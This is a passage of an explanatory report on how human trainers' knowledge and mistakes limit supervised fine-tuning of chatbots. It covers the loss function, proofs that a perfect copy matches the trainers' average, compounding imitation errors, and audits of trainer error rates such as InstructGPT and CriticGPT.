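# How human trainers' knowledge limits supervised fine-tuning of chatbots

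## How chatbots learn from answers written by people

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in any stretch of text. Its developers build it in two phases. During pretraining, they train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, until it predicts that text well. Then they teach it to act as an assistant. One standard way is to hire people to write good answers to sample requests, then train the model to reproduce those answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The people who write the answers have many names in the literature, including labelers, annotators, contractors and experts. In this report, *trainer* means any of them, and *demonstration* means an answer that a trainer has written for the model to copy.

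Because SFT trains a model to match the answers that trainers write, the model may learn their mistakes, and trainers cannot teach it what they don't know. How serious this is depends partly on what the model had already learned before fine-tuning.

### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining produces a base model, which takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to answer a question. An answer is a valid continuation, but so are more questions, as on a webpage that contains an exam or a list of essay topics. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the text could also validly continue with a remark that the question is important and that somebody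 raised it in some context.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a well-known example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, responds with four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage.

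The behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a certain list was for in a short piece of code, and it produced four multiple-choice options, A to D, without indicating which was right. On other attempts at the same question, it gave an answer about half of the time.

Newer base models still continue the text of a prompt instead of just answering it. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) asked three of them for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked pre-med student. Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with a question about how Clara could decide what to do. Google's Gemma 3 added a note on how the solution would be graded. When the researchers put five worked examples before the request, the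 base models often went on after the answer to write more question-answer pairs.

Pretraining and SFT are less distinct now than they were in 2020, and some base models answer questions more often than others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to several base models with no surrounding text and had another model sort the responses into answers and continuations. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and the researchers suspect that their developer, Alibaba, had put question-answer text into the pretraining data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats the older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because nobody can rule out that Llama and Mistral trained on the output of other language models. If they did, some recent base models have already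 copied answers from chatbots that earlier trainers had taught.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Developers first collect a prompt, the text that a user would type. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, list "What is the capital of California?" among prompts modeled on those customers sent to GPT-3. A trainer reads the prompt and writes a demonstration, such as "The capital of California is Sacramento."

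The computer then splits the demonstration into tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Write $x$ for the prompt. For each position $t$ the model gives the probability of the trainer's actual token, given the prompt and the part of the trainer's answer that comes before it. The training loss adds up how badly the model did:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "Sacramento" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.11. An optimisation program slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce $L$, then moves on to the next pair of prompt and demonstration. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, raising the probability of "Sacramento" lowers the combined probability of all the other candidates, such as "Los"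 (as in Los Angeles).

As Goldberg points out, supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, but on different text. Developers hope the model will generalise from a few thousand demonstrations to requests that no trainer saw.

The formula does not include whether an answer is true. If the trainer had written "Los Angeles", the same calculation would have raised the probability of "Los Angeles" and lowered that of the correct answer.

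### InstructGPT

A historical example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 and announced in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues describe the work in unusual detail. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired them through Upwork and Scale AI, and trained the models in three stages.

SFT came first, and it began with a shortage of prompts. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3 because it did not reliably follow them, so trainers had to write the first prompts as well as the answers. OpenAI trained an early model on these, put it online in early 2021, and collected more prompts from the people who tried it. The final SFT training set held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by trainers and 1,430 by customers. That total somewhat overstates the number of separate instructions, because for many tasks a trainer wrote one instruction with several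 example questions and answers, and OpenAI generated multiple training items from it by varying which examples appeared in the prompt.

The demonstrations were short. Answers to prompts that trainers had written averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18, or roughly a sentence, while answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. OpenAI asked the trainers to work out what the user wanted, take truthfulness into account, and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

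OpenAI trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally the signal to stop. But people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes, so OpenAI continued. Predicting what a trainer would write is evidently related to producing answers that people like, but it is a different goal.

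In the second stage, trainers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,207 prompts by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer.

The third stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and the optimiser adjusts it towards those that score well. The reward model scored answers to 31,144 customer prompts for which no trainer had written anything. Trainers preferred the answers of the largest finished model to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The model with SFT alone ranked between the two, ahead of GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. Not all developers follow this order. DeepSeek made its R1-Zero model by applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT.

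For the largest model, SFT also took only about 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI estimated that the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of pretraining's computation and data, and concluded that the procedure has limited power to teach new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had. The small amount of computation and data does not prove this, but the conclusion fits the example of the code question, which GPT-3 could answer but often didn't.

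### What is true, what the trainer knows and what the model knows

If most of a chatbot's knowledge comes from pretraining, three separate things bear on any factual answer: the truth, what the trainer knows, and what the base model has already learned. A good deal of confusion about SFT comes from mixing them up.

The trainer's knowledge is whatever the trainer can write, from memory or by looking it up. The model's knowledge is harder to determine because people see only its output. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty but could not, because they would have had to compare the model's statements with its "belief" about the right answer, which they could not observe. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements were correct.

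A model's answers can be a very poor measure of the knowledge stored in its weights. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of a standard set of 500 maths problems when it was given only the questions. It solved none when the researchers put the same questions in a template that described a conversation with an assistant and prescribed a format for the reply. The weights were identical in both runs, so the model had the same mathematical knowledge each time.

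In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what models know without relying on their output. They searched the numbers that a model computes internally for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values, and used it to answer yes-no questions. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this beat asking the models directly by 4% on average. The gap is modest, but it is some evidence that models carry information that doesn't appear in their answers. In this report, a base model knows a fact if some reasonable prompt or probe reliably gets the right answer from it.

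If the trainer answers the question about California's capital with "Sacramento" and the base model has already learned this fact, SFT teaches it almost nothing about California. The model learns to give a short, direct answer to this sort of question, and it may do the same with other facts it has learned, which is what developers want from SFT.

The trainer may instead give a correct answer that the base model hasn't learned. This is unlikely for California but realistic for the seat of an obscure county. The model may simply memorise the question and answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may learn more generally to give a name confidently whether or not it has learned the right one. Goldberg argues that generalising successfully from such examples means learning this behaviour, which produces hallucinations, false statements that the model presents as fact.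 Developers cannot easily avoid such examples because they don't know which facts the model lacks.

A trainer who believes the capital is Los Angeles creates the opposite problem. If the base model would have answered correctly, each training step on this demonstration moves probability away from the right answer. One bad example among thousands may do little damage to a well-established fact, but within SFT only another trainer's correct answer to a similar question can undo it. If the base model also leans towards Los Angeles, the demonstration reinforces a mistake the model learned from the web, and neither the trainer's knowledge nor the model's is enough to reveal it.

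Some trainers write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer. If the model could have answered correctly, this trains it to withhold the answer. Goldberg describes the same effect when developers train one model on another chatbot's output: if the old chatbot couldn't answer a question, the new model may learn to abstain even though it could have answered.

In all of these cases the computer minimises the same loss $L$, which depends on the demonstration and the model's current probabilities. The real capital of California affects $L$ only if the trainer wrote it down.

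Many requests have no true answer. Goldberg separates questions that draw on the model's own knowledge from tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarising, and from creative tasks. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, 12.4% were open-ended factual questions, while 45.6% were writing tasks such as "write a short story". A trainer's ignorance of geography does no harm to a story about a bear at the beach, but ignorance can harm other writing tasks, such as advertisements and essays, because they also contain factual statements.

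### The claim under examination

Researchers often claim some version of the idea that a chatbot that learns by copying people's answers can do no better than those people's knowledge allows. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a program that imitates flawlessly does no better than the source it copies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the slightly weaker claim that there is no reason to believe a model trained purely by imitation would generalise beyond the capability of the humans it imitates. Burns and colleagues write that such a model may also reproduce the errors people make.

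The claim is too strong as stated, partly because "the source" is rarely a single person on a single day. The 2018 paper itself acknowledges that imitators can beat humans by acting faster and by smoothing out inconsistencies in what humans do. A model that learns from 40 trainers might well be more consistent than most of them.

A program that copies a person's method can also apply it more widely than that person did. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the wider field in which programs learn from expert behaviour, reports that imitators can handle problems far larger than the expert could practically manage, and can cope with unfamiliar situations that share a structure with familiar ones. They are usually not meant to surpass the quality of the expert's work.

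And then there is everything the base model brings with it. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English, yet when Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. GPT-3, given the same request, had listed three more ideas for stories. The trainers had supplied very little French, so the language must have come almost entirely from pretraining. (The model had been through all three stages by then, so SFT can't take sole credit, and it often replied in English to requests in other languages.)

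So the claim holds best where the demonstrations determine what the answer says, as when a trainer writes "Los Angeles" and the model copies it. In the French story, the demonstrations determined little more than that the model should respond to a request. The more closely a model copies the demonstrations, the more of its behaviour they determine, and the argument for a ceiling starts from a model that copies perfectly.

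## Why copying sets a ceiling

The argument for a ceiling is that SFT pushes a model towards giving the same answers as its trainers in the same proportions, mistakes included, and any model that fully succeeds at this is exactly as good as the average trainer. Both claims have short mathematical proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real chatbots don't fully meet.

### Where the training loss is lowest

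The loss $L$ for one demonstration is the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model writes the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$.

Researchers who train robots by example call this method behaviour cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case, with each token as an action. Some results about robots and game-playing programs therefore also apply to chatbots.

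Trainers often give different answers to the same prompt. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen trainer answers $x$ with $y$. Averaged over a very large number of demonstrations, the loss for a prompt is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

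The entropy measures how much the trainers' answers vary, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the trainers'. It is never negative, which follows from the inequality $\log z \le z - 1$ for any positive $z$. By this inequality, minus the divergence, $\sum q \log (p/q)$, is at most $\sum (p - q)$, which is at most zero because the probabilities in each distribution sum to one. The divergence is zero only if $p$ and $q$ agree on every answer, so the average loss is lowest when the model reproduces the trainers' distribution exactly.

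Suppose 80% of trainers write that California's capital is Sacramento and 20% write Los Angeles. Here is the average loss for three models that divide their probability between these two answers:

| Probability of "Sacramento" | Average loss | Part due to KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The model that is right 99% of the time has the highest loss of the three, higher even than the model that is no better than a coin toss. Further training on these demonstrations would push the 99% model's accuracy down towards 80%.

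Neither term measures truth, and neither does the loss for a single answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) makes the related criticism that the objective used to fine-tune on human-written summaries does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones.

A more elaborate design does not change which behaviour best satisfies the same training objective. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) compares robot controllers that copy actions directly with controllers that first predict what will happen next and then infer a matching action. Given unlimited demonstrations and an exact fit, both kinds choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrations. Predicting the future may make learning easier, but in this setting it doesn't make the finished controller better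 than the behaviour it copied.

### A perfect copy scores the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the idea of a ceiling into a theorem. They imagine $k$ trainers, where trainer $i$ answers prompt $x$ with $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. For each prompt, one trainer chosen at random writes the demonstration, and every trainer has the same chance of being chosen. The distribution of demonstrations is therefore the average of the trainers:

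$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A reward $r(x, y)$ measures how good an answer is, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score $R(f)$ is the average reward when $f$ answers a set of test prompts. Write $\hat{p}$ for the model with the lowest average loss. Zhang and colleagues define *transcendence* as

$$R(\hat{p}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model has to beat the best trainer on the test as a whole. Beating most of the trainers, or beating the best one on a few questions, isn't enough.

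Their Proposition 1 is that this never happens if the model draws its answers from the probabilities it learned, without changing them. Whoever the trainers are and whatever the test prompts, at least one trainer scores at least as well as the model. The proof fits on one line:

$$R(\hat{p}) = R(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The first equality holds because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces $q$. The next holds because the expected reward for any prompt, $\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$, is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the trainers' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

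Take three trainers who are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time on the same kinds of questions. Each writes a third of the demonstrations, so the share of correct demonstrations is (90 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 60%. A perfect copy is also right 60% of the time. It behaves as if it picked one of the three at random for every question and passed on that person's answer. (It's a coincidence that 60% is also the middle trainer's score. If the weakest trainer were never right, the copy would score 50%.)

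The best trainer scores much higher than the copy, and in this setting the only way to close the gap is to change who writes the demonstrations. The copy would score 75% if the weakest trainer were removed and 90% if only the best one remained. Hiring more trainers raises the copy's score only if they are better than the current average.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran an experiment under conditions close to these. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned them in pretraining. Each simulated trainer had a fixed share of the facts right and plausible errors, such as the wrong country, in place of the rest. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs generated by these trainers, then tested it at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks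 its words. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, the model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each trainer had right, as Proposition 1 predicts.

### Average, best or combined

The claim that a copy can't be better than its trainers has at least three readings. It can mean that the copy is no better than the average trainer, the best trainer, or all the trainers combined. For the three trainers in the example, the ceiling is 60% on the first reading and 90% on the second.

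The combined ceiling depends on how much the trainers' knowledge overlaps. If the weaker trainers know only things the best one also knows, the ceiling is still 90%. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8% of questions, so at least one has the right answer 97.2% of the time.

Proposition 1 sets the ceiling at the level of the best trainer, but its proof gives a much lower ceiling, the trainers' average. The 2018 paper on reward modeling quoted in the previous section compares an imitator with "the source", which could mean one person or a whole pool of demonstrations. Meta's paper on its Llama 2 chatbot sets the ceiling at the level of the best annotators.

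The difference matters when somebody reports that a model has surpassed its trainers. In the example, a copy that scored 75% would disprove the average reading but not the other two. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Its answers may cover more than any one of its trainers knew and still include only what at least one of them knew.

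No theorem makes the trainers' combined knowledge a strict limit, either. Suppose one trainer knows which town a company is based in and another knows who its mayor is. A model that learned both facts could name the mayor of the company's town, which neither trainer could do alone. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization". It requires the model to answer a question that no trainer answered, whereas Proposition 1 assumes that every prompt has some chance of appearing in training.

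### Which assumptions real chatbots break

Proposition 1 assumes unlimited demonstrations, a perfect fit to them, trainers who all answer the same kinds of questions, ordinary sampling, and no other source of knowledge. Real chatbots violate each assumption to some extent, but this doesn't always help them.

Without the assumption that all trainers answer the same kinds of questions, a perfect copy can outscore every one of them. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, a doctor is the reverse, and the test is half legal and half medical. Each scores 60%. If they divide the demonstrations at random, a perfect copy also scores 60%. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the legal answers and the doctor writes 90% of the medical ones, the copy scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% with ordinary sampling.

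Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two trainers $a$ and $b$. Write $r_a$ and $r_b$ for their expected rewards on a prompt, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ for the probabilities that each of them writes its demonstration. A copy can beat both trainers only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

This means trainers must tend to write more of the answers on the subjects they are better at, but that alone is not enough for the copy to beat the better trainer. The copy's score is the average of the two trainers' scores plus half of this quantity, so the quantity must also exceed the gap between their scores. For the lawyer and the doctor, the quantity is 0.48 and the gap is zero.

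InstructGPT's trainers probably met this condition to some degree. They wrote most of the SFT prompts themselves, and people making up questions are likely to choose subjects they know something about. A developer can strengthen the effect by sending each prompt to a specialist. The result is still well within the trainers' combined ceiling, because one of them wrote each right answer.

Developers can also lower the sampling temperature so that the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, which can work like a majority vote among the trainers. Zhang and colleagues used this to train chess programs that played better than any of the players whose games they learned from.

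Unlimited data is out of reach. A single demonstration for a prompt reveals very little about how often other trainers would have answered differently, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) shows, in a simplified setting, that a model trained by standard copying on limited data can overfit to the actions it has observed and never take others that the demonstrator sometimes takes. In a chatbot, this might remove a rare mistake, or it might equally remove a rare correct answer. Losing a correct answer could also hamper later RL, which can't favour an answer that the model never produces.

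Matching trainers' answers perfectly is hard even if the trainers never make mistakes. A maths question can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. To match the trainers' distribution, a model must learn which of these a trainer would pick, though a user needs only one that works. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that maximising the likelihood of demonstrations can fail in such cases even when every demonstration is correct. They present another method, which assumes that the rule for what counts as a good answer belongs to a limited set of candidates but assumes nothing about the trainer's habits. The method is guaranteed to learn to answer nearly as well as the trainer, but not better, so it can bring a model closer to the ceiling without raising it.

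The remaining assumption, that the model has no other source of knowledge, is false because chatbots start from pretrained base models. But this would make no difference if the model had unlimited demonstrations for every prompt and fit them perfectly. The loss is lowest when the model matches the trainers' distribution of answers, wherever training starts, so a base model that knew about Sacramento would still end up answering "Los Angeles" 20% of the time. Knowledge from pretraining can help a chatbot outperform its trainers only because SFT is short and its demonstrations cover few of the questions people ask.

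### How a copy can fall below its trainers

Imperfect copying can also do harm. Even a model that copies the written answers exactly can perform worse than the trainer who wrote them if the trainer used information that the model doesn't get. Yu separates a demonstrator's actual behaviour from the part of it that a learner can predict from the information it receives.

For example, suppose trainers answer "Is it sunny outside?" by looking out the window. They are always right, and it is sunny on 70% of days. A model that sees only the question learns to say yes 70% of the time. Its answers are independent of the weather, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this case because the right answer depends on something outside the prompt.

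Long tasks create a different problem. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell studied programs that learn to play video games, including a driving game, from demonstrations. A good driver stays on the road, so they provide few examples of how to get back onto it. If a program trained on that driver's examples drifts off the road, it is in a situation it never learned to handle and may make more mistakes.

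Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and at each step, in situations the demonstrator gets into, the copy departs from what the demonstrator would do with probability $\varepsilon$. If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved that it can be as high as about $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that this bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the expected number of mistakes does grow with the square of the task's length.

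Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple way to see where the square comes from. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the copy never recovers, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T - t + 1$ in total. Adding this up over all possible values of $t$ gives the expected loss. With one mistake per thousand steps, the results are:

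| Steps in the task | Steps lost if each mistake affects one step | Steps lost if the copy never recovers | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 89 if the copy can't recover, but only by 10 if it can.

In a chatbot, each token is a step. If the model writes a wrong number early in a calculation, it has to continue from that number, and if the trainers never made that error, their demonstrations contain no example of what to write next. InstructGPT's demonstrations were short, so errors had little room to build up, but they have much more in a long proof or a day of programming.

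How much harm this does depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if a single mistake would add at most $u$ to the cost when the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When $u$ is small, this grows only in proportion to $T$. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the copy itself gets into, which ordinary demonstrations don't train for. In their method, DAgger, the copy acts, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations it reached, and these answers are added to the training data. The chatbot equivalent would be to have trainers continue or correct the model's own drafts.

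More recent theory is kinder to plain copying. Rohatgi and colleagues set out a guarantee for models that are able to represent the trainers' distribution exactly. Let quality be a score from 0 to 1 for a whole answer. With $n$ demonstrations and $M$ candidate models to choose from, the copy's expected quality falls below the trainers' by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log (M/\delta)}{n}}$$

except with a small probability $\delta$. The length of the answer doesn't appear, and four times as many demonstrations halve the possible shortfall. This is compatible with the earlier results. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Rohatgi and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens, and if the model uses the same weights at every position, it can learn from all of them and make fewer errors per token.

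The guarantee fails when no available model matches the trainers. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which every answer is a string of zeros and ones. With strings of 100 digits, trainers write random digits on 99% of prompts, as if tossing a fair coin, and only ones on the other 1%. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the probability of a one slightly on the common prompts and strongly on the rare prompts.

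When this number is zero, the model copies perfectly on the common prompts and fails on the rare ones. But the average loss is lowest when the number is as high as possible. Raising it that far cuts the loss on each rare prompt from 69 to 31 and adds only about 0.12 on each common prompt, so the average loss falls even though common prompts are 99 times as frequent. The resulting model writes too many ones on the common prompts, about 52.5%, and still has practically no chance of writing a hundred ones in a row on the rare prompts.

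By a standard measure of distance between distributions, Jiang and colleagues show that the model's error in this construction exceeds the smallest achievable error by a factor proportional to the answer's length. More data and better optimisation don't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum. For simple models of this type, they also found an efficient training method that makes the factor grow only with the square root of the length. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and can probably match its trainers much more closely, so the effect is likely to be greatest for small models that learn from long and varied answers.

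## Where trainers' mistakes come from and how common they are

A model that copies its trainers perfectly is right as often as they are on average, so its maximum accuracy depends on how often they are wrong. Independent mistakes, which differ from trainer to trainer, are much more likely to cancel out than shared mistakes, which many trainers make.

### Five sources of error

The simplest source of mistakes is ignorance. Trainers who don't know the seat of an obscure county, and don't look it up, have to guess. They will probably guess different towns, so their mistakes are mostly independent. Trainers tend to make the same mistake when one wrong guess is more tempting than the others. Somebody who doesn't know California's capital is more likely to write Los Angeles than Fresno, because Los Angeles is the state's biggest city.

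A common misconception leads many trainers to make the same mistake. For example, the questions Ouyang and colleagues used to test InstructGPT's truthfulness include whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Trainers who believe it can will all say yes, and they have no reason to look it up.

Specialists have misconceptions too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether a particle on a spring, slowed by resistance, can ever return to its resting position sooner when the resistance is below the level physicists call critical. The reference answer was no, but a reviewer pointed out that critical resistance gives the fastest return without overshooting, which is not necessarily the fastest return. Anyone who remembers the rule but forgets the condition about overshooting will make the same mistake.

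Trainers who are short of time make slips and leave things out. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), people recorded whether machine-learning papers contained certain kinds of annotation. The researchers rechecked 100 of these records using a language model and found 26% wrong, although all had passed quality control. People had often overlooked fine details. Slips are mostly independent, since one trainer drops a minus sign where another misreads a date. Omissions are probably less so, because people in a hurry tend to skip the same tedious parts.

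A faulty instruction affects everyone who follows it. OpenAI told InstructGPT's trainers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, though it reversed this order for the final evaluations. A trainer who wrote a useful answer containing a doubtful fact was therefore following instructions. It's hard to say how many errors this caused. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, where the effect could be measured. A program that generated the reference answers to 300 tax questions left out a rule that a certain amount cannot fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the answers.

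Finally, a trainer may paste in a chatbot's answer, including any mistakes the chatbot made. Trainers who use the same chatbot are likely to submit the same mistakes.

### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's trainers

In OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT trainers, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with its researchers' judgements, and the researchers scored the written responses from 1 to 7. The cutoffs, which OpenAI applied loosely, were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average writing score of 6.

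The aim was to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. The test didn't examine subject expertise, though ranking answers well presumably takes some general knowledge. Of the nineteen trainers who answered a voluntary survey, two had finished only high school, ten had at most an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's, and none had a doctorate. They were fairly educated, but customers could ask about any subject.

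When two of these trainers ranked the same answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. In an earlier project on summaries, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other at a similar rate, 73%.

Trainers can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement rate only sets limits on their accuracy. Suppose one of two answers is better, and two trainers each pick one. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, but if they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. With an agreement rate of 72.6%, their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 13.7%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 86.3%, if they are right every time.

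To narrow this down, one has to assume something about their mistakes. If both trainers are right with probability $a$ and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This equals 72.6% when $a$ is about 84% (or 16%, if the trainers are much worse than chance). The calculation fails when trainers share mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. For example, trainers who all believe that coughing stops heart attacks agree perfectly on that question. The unscreened group's higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they were better judges. Disagreement also isn't always a sign of error, since two people can reasonably prefer different stories about a frog.

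### What experienced programmers missed

Researchers can measure how many mistakes people overlook by planting some and checking whether people find them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with Python code that ChatGPT had written.

A contractor first inserted a subtle bug into the code and described it as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the contractor also checked that a language model missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly. Another contractor then wrote a critique of the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained with RL to write critiques that contractors rated highly. Finally, contractors who did not know who or what had written each critique judged whether it had identified the inserted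 bug.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%. Both models still caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models but considered these reviewers representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI relied on.

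The researchers gave three main reasons for the contractors' poor results. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments than the models. The second was that they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was that some of the bugs were hard to spot.

One of the paper's sample critiques shows how specialised the necessary knowledge can be. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT flagged the problem, but a programmer with five years' experience who had never worked on security could easily miss it.

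Contractors probably missed less in ordinary work than in the experiment, because the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones contractors had caught in ChatGPT's code. The models' critiques also included far more trivial or imaginary problems than people's did. On difficult competition problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs worked, critiques from an early model didn't significantly help them.

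### Why 24% is not the error rate

McAleese and colleagues also looked for mistakes that nobody had planted. They ran CriticGPT on a large subset of the answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication, a second contractor without a critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

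The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which are more likely than average to contain mistakes, so it doesn't show that 24% of the training data was bad. If CriticGPT flagged half of the "flawless" answers, the reviewers confirmed problems in 12% of that whole group, and if it flagged a tenth, in 2.4%. These percentages leave out mistakes in unflagged answers and in answers that the first annotator had already rated poorly. The 24% may also be too high, because CriticGPT sometimes invented problems and a critique can persuade a reviewer that a good answer is bad.

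For the same reason, the two figures don't show that a critique makes people four times as good at finding mistakes. The 6% may be closer to the rate of problems in "flawless" answers generally. But it includes only problems that a second person noticed without help, and the experiment with planted bugs suggests that people miss a lot.

Other audits have the same limitation. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a set of questions about the Islamic scholarly tradition, a trial run with language models flagged 462 questions, and experts confirmed that 112 of them (also 24%, by coincidence) needed correction. Again, this isn't the rate for the whole set. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a set of questions about long documents, acknowledges that its corrections come from a biased subset of the data and that the overall error rate is unknown.

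### Error rates in questions written by experts

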